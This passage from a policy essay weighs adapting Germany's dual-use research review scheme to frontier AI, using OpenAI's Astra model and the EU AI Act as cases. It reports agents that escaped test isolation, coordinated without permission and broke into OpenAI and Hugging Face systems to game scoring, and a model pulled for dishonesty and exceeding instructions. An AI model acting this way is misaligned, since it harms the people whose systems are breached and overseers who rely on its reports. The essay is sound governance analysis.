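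König also had to decide how much to publish, because describing what AI can do might give somebody the idea of trying it. He concluded that parliament could not form a realistic view of the risks without this information, most of which was already public. His argument resembles the one for publishing the bird-flu papers, but his case is easier because he was summarising open sources rather than releasing a new method.

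One of König's options is a national advisory body of experts from several disciplines. Unlike the DURC Commission, it would advise the state on controls for AI models and data instead of voting on projects. It could also be part of an "if-then" strategy, which he takes from the US National Academies. Experts would keep reassessing the risks, and certain findings would lead to new assessments and, if necessary, stricter measures.

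Deciding on these findings in advance would make it harder for officials to move the threshold when a decision became inconvenient. But it is difficult to choose what to measure, because a threshold based on knowledge tests might already have been crossed, while one based on novices' success in the laboratory would not have been. König's summary does not specify the thresholds, and neither did the Council.

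He does not extend this approach to loss of control. Even when he discusses laboratories where an AI system plans and carries out experiments, he worries about the people who might use them. This is reasonable in a study of biological weapons, but it means the defence committee's question determined which kind of AI catastrophe the assessors examined.

### A specific request or a biological subject

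The 2014 opinion, König's study and the 2023 opinion fit two explanations equally well. Advisory bodies may take up catastrophe when the state asks them a specific question about it, as the government did before the 2014 opinion and the defence committee did before König's study. Schäuble asked a much broader question, and the 2023 opinion he received was broader too. Alternatively, biosecurity may have been a special case because it lay within bioethics, where the Ethics Council had most of its experience. König's study was also about biology, while most of the 2023 opinion was not.

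The Joint Committee is a better test, although not a very good one. Its mandate covers all sciences and requires it to monitor new developments, so it could take up AI without a government request. It did, with examples including battle planning and chemistry, which counts against the idea that only bioethicists notice such dangers. However, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert gave generative AI about one page of an 89-page report, whereas König wrote a whole study and could draw on two commissioned expert reports. A specific request seems to affect whether advisers have the time and money to analyse a danger more than whether they mention it.

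The subject also matters because these advisers looked most closely at the danger of someone making a familiar kind of weapon, for which treaties, lists of agents and experts already existed. Loss of control over AI has no such history in German research oversight. The government could ask the Ethics Council a specific question about it to find out whether a request is enough to get it examined. The Council could also take it up without being asked.

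## Applying the review scheme to frontier AI

Lawmakers could adapt the Ethics Council's 2014 scheme to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but they would have to replace some of its main parts. An AI company could consult an outside commission before a dangerous training run, much as virologists would have had to do before a dangerous experiment. But the definition of dual use research of concern (DURC) covers only misuse by other people. The Council also relied on funders to give the commission's votes some force, and frontier developers hardly depend on public grants.

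### Proposals to treat AI research as DURC

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, made the most direct proposal. They took seven categories of worrying experiment from US biosecurity policy and looked for an equivalent of each in language models. These are four of them:

| Work on a germ that would | Equivalent for language models |
|---|---|
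| make it more harmful | Persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| weaken immunity or vaccines | Models improve faster than watermarks, fact-checking and other countermeasures |
| change its range of hosts | Falling costs let more people misuse models |
| make hosts more susceptible | People come to depend on content that AI has written |

Some of these equivalents are forced. A virologist can decide not to change a virus's range of hosts, but models get cheaper through the work of a whole industry, so no single project is responsible. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also concluded that generative AI research in general counts as DURC. The Council's commission was workable because it would have reviewed so few projects. If every language model project counted as DURC, the commission would have no way to find the dangerous ones.

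Grinbaum and Adomaitis did not want to ban this research and thought voluntary commitments might be enough. They expected much of the benefit to be symbolic, because politicians would recognise how much AI can change society. They also acknowledged drawbacks. Restrictions could make it harder to publish models openly, and less established researchers might struggle to comply. American biosecurity guidelines had called for scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which is hard to do in a laboratory. The benefits of a general-purpose model are also hard to estimate, because it has no single intended use. The most serious drawback is that DURC rules usually work through government funding, but private companies pay for most generative AI.

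Another objection is that even developers do not reliably know how an AI system works inside or what its long-term consequences will be. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), Buhmann and Fieseler argued in 2023 that this makes AI harder to govern than fields such as bioethics. The uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any single assessment, but biology probably differs only in degree, since the Australian team did not expect its mousepox virus to kill immune mice either.

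The same copyright paper applies the DURC concept to tools that people could use to get around copyright. Copyright may well need better rules, but a commission that reviewed such cases would have less time for anything that could kill thousands of people.

Narrower proposals are more convincing. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) describes tests of how well language models can operate protein-design programs, and recommends extending DURC oversight to the design of germs on a computer. It notes that the 2024 US policy covered federally funded laboratory work but largely exempted this kind of design work. That policy never took effect, so the gap is larger than the paper suggests. The German Ethics Council had already listed bioinformatics among the relevant fields, so its definition could probably cover a virus designed on a computer, but not a company training a general-purpose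 model that later turns out to be good at such design.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes a scheme for classifying experiments in which researchers deliberately train models to deceive. This is close to the Council's idea, since the researchers know they are making something dangerous. But the paper concedes that the scheme's safeguards remain recommendations unless review boards, conferences or funders adopt them. Its authors also classified all eight trial cases themselves, so it is unclear whether others would classify them the same way.

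### When a company would have to consult

Under the Council's proposal, researchers' duty to consult would depend mainly on what they intended to do to a listed germ. An AI company usually intends to make its model better at many things at once, some of them dangerous. The natural substitute for intent is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company must take additional precautions.

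Companies already have such thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such company policies, the first from September 2023. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

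The thresholds depend on a judgement about how much harm is too much, and the Council found no generally accepted criteria for making it. A company and a legislature have each chosen numbers, but very different ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

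Timing is harder because the Council wanted researchers to consult before they started, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. A duty that applied only once a company knew its model was Critical would therefore have taken effect only after much of the training was done.

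The law could instead require a company to consult when it *expects* that a model might cross the threshold. OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, so it would have had good reason to think a stronger successor might reach Critical. Lawmakers could also base the requirement on the amount of computation used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer can work out that number in advance. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a false alarm does little harm if the company only has to talk to a commission.

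OpenAI has since proposed another measure, perplexity, based on how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company would combine it with other evaluations to set common limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code, so a commission would be unwise to rely on them.

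The case for applying the Council's procedure to frontier AI is still quite good. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and OpenAI has so far announced one model at its highest cybersecurity level. A commission could review these training runs one by one, as the Council intended for dual-use research of concern (DURC), and would have fewer hidden projects to look for than in biology.

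### Astra, step by step

If a law had required OpenAI to consult a commission about Astra, the commission could not have answered every question in one meeting, because the danger a model poses changes as its training continues and as more people get access to it.

| Step | Question | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Could the model reach the Critical level? | The company, using results from earlier models that outsiders can check |
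| Before training | Would the safeguards contain such a model? | Security engineers who do not work for the company |
| During training | What can it do, and does it stay within its instructions? | The company's testers, government agencies and independent evaluators |
| Before staff use it | Which tools and networks may it reach? | The company and the commission's security experts |
| Before release | Do the benefits to defenders justify the help to attackers? | The commission, after hearing from cyber-defence agencies and the people who run hospitals or power grids |
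| After release | Have users or the model broken the limits? | The company, with a duty to report incidents |

OpenAI answered several of these questions by itself. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical. During the evaluation, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws in widely used software and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI was reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. It released Astra two days after publishing *Path to Astra* (*Safety overview*, 2026).

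The two flaws are evidence of both the benefit and the danger. Defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, but an attacker with the same model might find the next one first. The code's question about safer alternatives would have been useful here, and OpenAI's own answer was reasonable. The company restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. A commission might have approved that plan or wanted more time for repairs before the general release.

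The obvious objection is that a review would take too long. Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the release, and only some of Germany's local ethics committees decide a case that quickly. A commission that had followed the project since before training would have had a better chance of deciding in time. OpenAI also set the deadline itself, and the company has shown that it can wait. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks that summer and held back a larger run until 28 August. In the autumn it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest with users about its actions and had exceeded its instructions in tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

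Delay means that defenders get the tool later, and a less careful competitor may overtake the company. OpenAI complained that it had to pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. This is an argument for a common duty to consult, because then all the companies would have to wait.

### An incident that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could attack software. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, copies of a model working on their own, had exchanged messages without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly,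 and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The incident would fall outside the Council's definition even without the words "life sciences". DURC is work whose results *others* could directly misapply, and here no other person misapplied anything. The Council plainly meant people, such as terrorists, and courts would probably not stretch a legal duty by counting the agents themselves as "others".

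The code's clause on reporting comparable risks outside the definition is more promising, because the German Ethics Council did not restrict it to misuse. An AI company could reasonably report a model that might break out of its test environment, at least if the possible damage was large enough. But the code is about biosecurity, which the Council defined as protection against misuse, so a company could also reasonably decide that the clause did not apply.

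The clause also depends on somebody noticing the danger and telling the right people. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. If the warning did not reach the company's own managers, it would probably not have reached a commission under a voluntary clause.

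It would be better to change the definition so that a law could cover any model that might cause severe harm, whether because people misuse it or because it acts without authorisation. OpenAI already considers both possibilities for models like Astra. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies, also includes certain acts that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that would be crimes if a human committed them.

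A wider definition would change how the commission reasons about probability. It could partly assess loss of control with the methods that the Council accepted for laboratory accidents, because testers can repeat an experiment thousands of times. After the incident, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra attempted none.

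A model may still do something that it never did in tests. If it makes no such attempt in *n* independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, for example, the rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which would mean about 30 agents in 10,000 making such an attempt. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. The calculation assumes that agents act independently, but the agents in July shared discoveries and drew one another into the attack. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

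According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of the damage in the incident was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. A commission that examined models only before release would not have seen it. Reviewing the training plan might not have been enough either, because the attack came from a test, run with reduced safeguards, of how dangerous the models were. Researchers in the ferret experiments also created a danger in order to study it. A commission for AI would therefore have to approve tests as well as training runs.

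The incident is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody died and the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. It is much stronger evidence that a definition limited to misuse leaves out some real risks.

### Who could review a model

Many of the people who know enough to sit on an AI commission work for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to work for them. Wilholt described the same conflict of interest at the 2013 hearing, but much more money is involved in AI.

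METR's investigation of the July incident gives some idea of what outsiders can do at present. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read the agents' messages and studied about 1,300 records of individual runs. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. Its own investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around 400,000 dollars.

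METR stood by its conclusions and thought the access set an excellent precedent. It also admitted that its worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again had influenced its editing. Any investigator who needs an invitation has this problem to some degree. A commission could avoid it if it had a legal right to the records, but it would still need people who understood them.

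METR thinks a thorough investigation should let outsiders run the models themselves, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies will object that this exposes trade secrets, and some of the information would also help attackers. These risks justify vetting the reviewers and making them liable for leaks, but they don't justify leaving the decision to the company, since the Council's commission would also have had to handle dangerous methods before publication.

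Companies could begin with committees of their own. Arık and Michl (2025), in *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research*, compared voluntary committees in hospitals, banks and dual-use research. The Dutch bank Rabobank has had one since 1998, and such committees consider matters like whether to exclude clients from the arms industry, so private firms can tolerate ethical advice. But Arık and Michl studied what members thought made their committees work well, and the committees could only advise. The study therefore doesn't show that a committee would stop a training run on which a company had spent heavily.

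### A vote without a grant to refuse

A frontier developer could ignore a negative vote and carry on with its investors' money. The Council's scheme had the same gap for pharmaceutical companies, but in frontier AI nearly every case would involve a privately funded developer.

The approval procedure that some Council members wanted fits AI better, because it would also bind private companies. For AI, the procedure could set a deadline for the authority's decision, so that companies would not wait indefinitely. The constitutional objections would be somewhat weaker for a commercial product than for a scientific paper, although the Council reads German freedom of research as protecting industrial research too.

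No existing arrangement combines an independent review before training with the power to stop it.

| Arrangement | Who judges | When | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Mainly when a model is on the EU market | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |
| California's act | The company, under a policy it has to publish | Mainly before release | Fines for breaking its own policy |
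| OpenAI's safety reviews | OpenAI's advisory group, with oversight by a board committee | Before each new stage | OpenAI holds the model back |

The EU has the strongest of these powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is more. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. This resembles the duty to consult that the Council proposed, except that the company need not wait for an answer. The other weakness is the limited coverage of internal use. OpenAI's framework for complying with the European and Californian rules covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models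 only "in some cases", where the models might get round human oversight. It is unclear how much of this would apply to a prototype like the one in July.

American arrangements rely more on audits. Illinois has an audit law, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors. An auditor can usefully check whether a company followed its own rules, but that is a different task from deciding whether a particular training run is worth the risk.

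OpenAI has proposed another instrument, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces it to safety-critical industries. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a model. The Council thought nobody could set such a limit for misuse by terrorists, so a convincing safety case is likely to be easier to make for a model's own behaviour than for its misuse.

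On 29 September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and its guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to release. According to InfoCom, OpenAI then proposed requiring all companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set limit.

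OpenAI's proposal to reverse the burden of proof for its own industry is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which the Council avoided. Support from a leading developer weakens the objection that such a rule would be intolerable. However, OpenAI has left open how to enforce the limits and what governments should do, and for now it both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

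Unlike Germany's research organisations, OpenAI claims to want a law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could develop useful tests, which parliaments could write into law. But the Bundestag rejected a DURC Commission partly because the scientists had an alternative ready, and a legislature could easily reject mandatory AI rules for the same reason.

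A German commission would have little to review, since the companies discussed here are American. The Council suggested that the EU consider its own DURC Commission, and for AI an EU commission would make more sense, because companies want access to the European market.

### Releasing the weights

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is the counterpart of publishing a dangerous paper. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The company cannot recall the weights, just as a journal cannot recall a method it has published. The Council's rule that research should be published openly in principle, but restricted in exceptional cases, would apply fairly well to weights.

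AI companies can also keep a model's weights private and let people use it over the internet, where the companies can refuse requests and close accounts. A virologist has no comparable control over a method after sharing it with a colleague. The *ABLE* paper recommends different levels of access depending on a researcher's verified credentials.

This control is imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has other filters behind the model's own refusals. Somebody could also steal the model's weights, so a commission would have to examine the company's security even if the company never meant to publish them.

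Open release lets researchers study a model for themselves, and it means small laboratories and poorer countries need not depend on a few companies. Grinbaum and Adomaitis wanted to keep restrictions on open models to a minimum for this kind of reason. Their concern is persuasive for most models, but less so for one that can attack well-protected systems by itself. A commission would also have to consider whether similar weights were already available, in which case withholding one more set would achieve little. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its July prototype soon. That could justify giving defenders early access, or setting a common rule on release before the other models arrive, but it hardly justifies each company ignoring the danger because the next one will.

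### Whether catastrophe would crowd out present harms

Many people who work on discrimination, surveillance or deepfakes worry that concern about catastrophe would draw attention away from their subjects. This worry deserves to be taken seriously, because software that wrongly refuses someone a benefit harms an identifiable person today, while people can use a possible death toll in the millions to win almost any argument about priorities, even if the evidence for it is thin. The Hamburg law professor made a similar complaint about biosecurity. Companies may also be more comfortable discussing a future disaster, which makes their products sound powerful, than a present complaint that could lead to a lawsuit.

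The German Ethics Council would be vulnerable to this problem because it can write only a few opinions. Its opinion on humans and machines took almost two and a half years. If it spent the next two years on loss of control, schools and welfare offices might wait longer for advice on software they already use. Both subjects might also require the same few AI experts.

So far, however, catastrophic risk has received less attention in Germany than other AI issues, as the 2023 opinion and the local committees' AI cases show. A council that gave some of its time to catastrophe would be filling a gap. A broad definition of DURC could also crowd out catastrophic risk. Grinbaum and Adomaitis include bias, toxic language and disinformation in theirs, and a commission with that remit might seldom consider mass deaths.

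A separate commission with a narrow legal definition of what it reviews would reduce both dangers, since it would not take up the Council's meetings or decide about ordinary software. It would still compete for money and political attention. Parliament could fund it separately and require the regular evaluation to cover its effect on work on present harms. Some measures would help with both present harms and catastrophic risk, such as access for independent testers, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

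### What would remain for an ethics council

An ethics council should not try to test models or vote on training runs. Its members meet part-time, come from many disciplines and would need months to learn what a specialist already knows. The Council recognised this in 2014 when it proposed a commission instead of offering to review the flu experiments itself.

An ethics council could do more about the questions that testing cannot answer. One is whether the law should apply at 50 deaths or at several thousand, and security engineers have no special authority on that. The people who benefit from a powerful model may not be the ones whose hospital loses its computers in an attack. The council could examine whether the benefits to the first group justify the risk to the second, hear from both, and publish its members' disagreements, as the German council did in 2014.

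OpenAI has more or less invited someone to do this. The company thinks society has to decide how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, it wrote that the decision whether to proceed with systems that improve themselves without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Voters and parliaments need somebody to explain the choices, preferably not only the companies.

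The Council could also propose who should sit on a commission and help parliament judge every few years whether the commission was working. It would be well placed to ask for lay members, whom its own scheme left out. None of this would bind OpenAI or the European Commission, but the Council could do it before a new regulator could start work, because it needs no new law.
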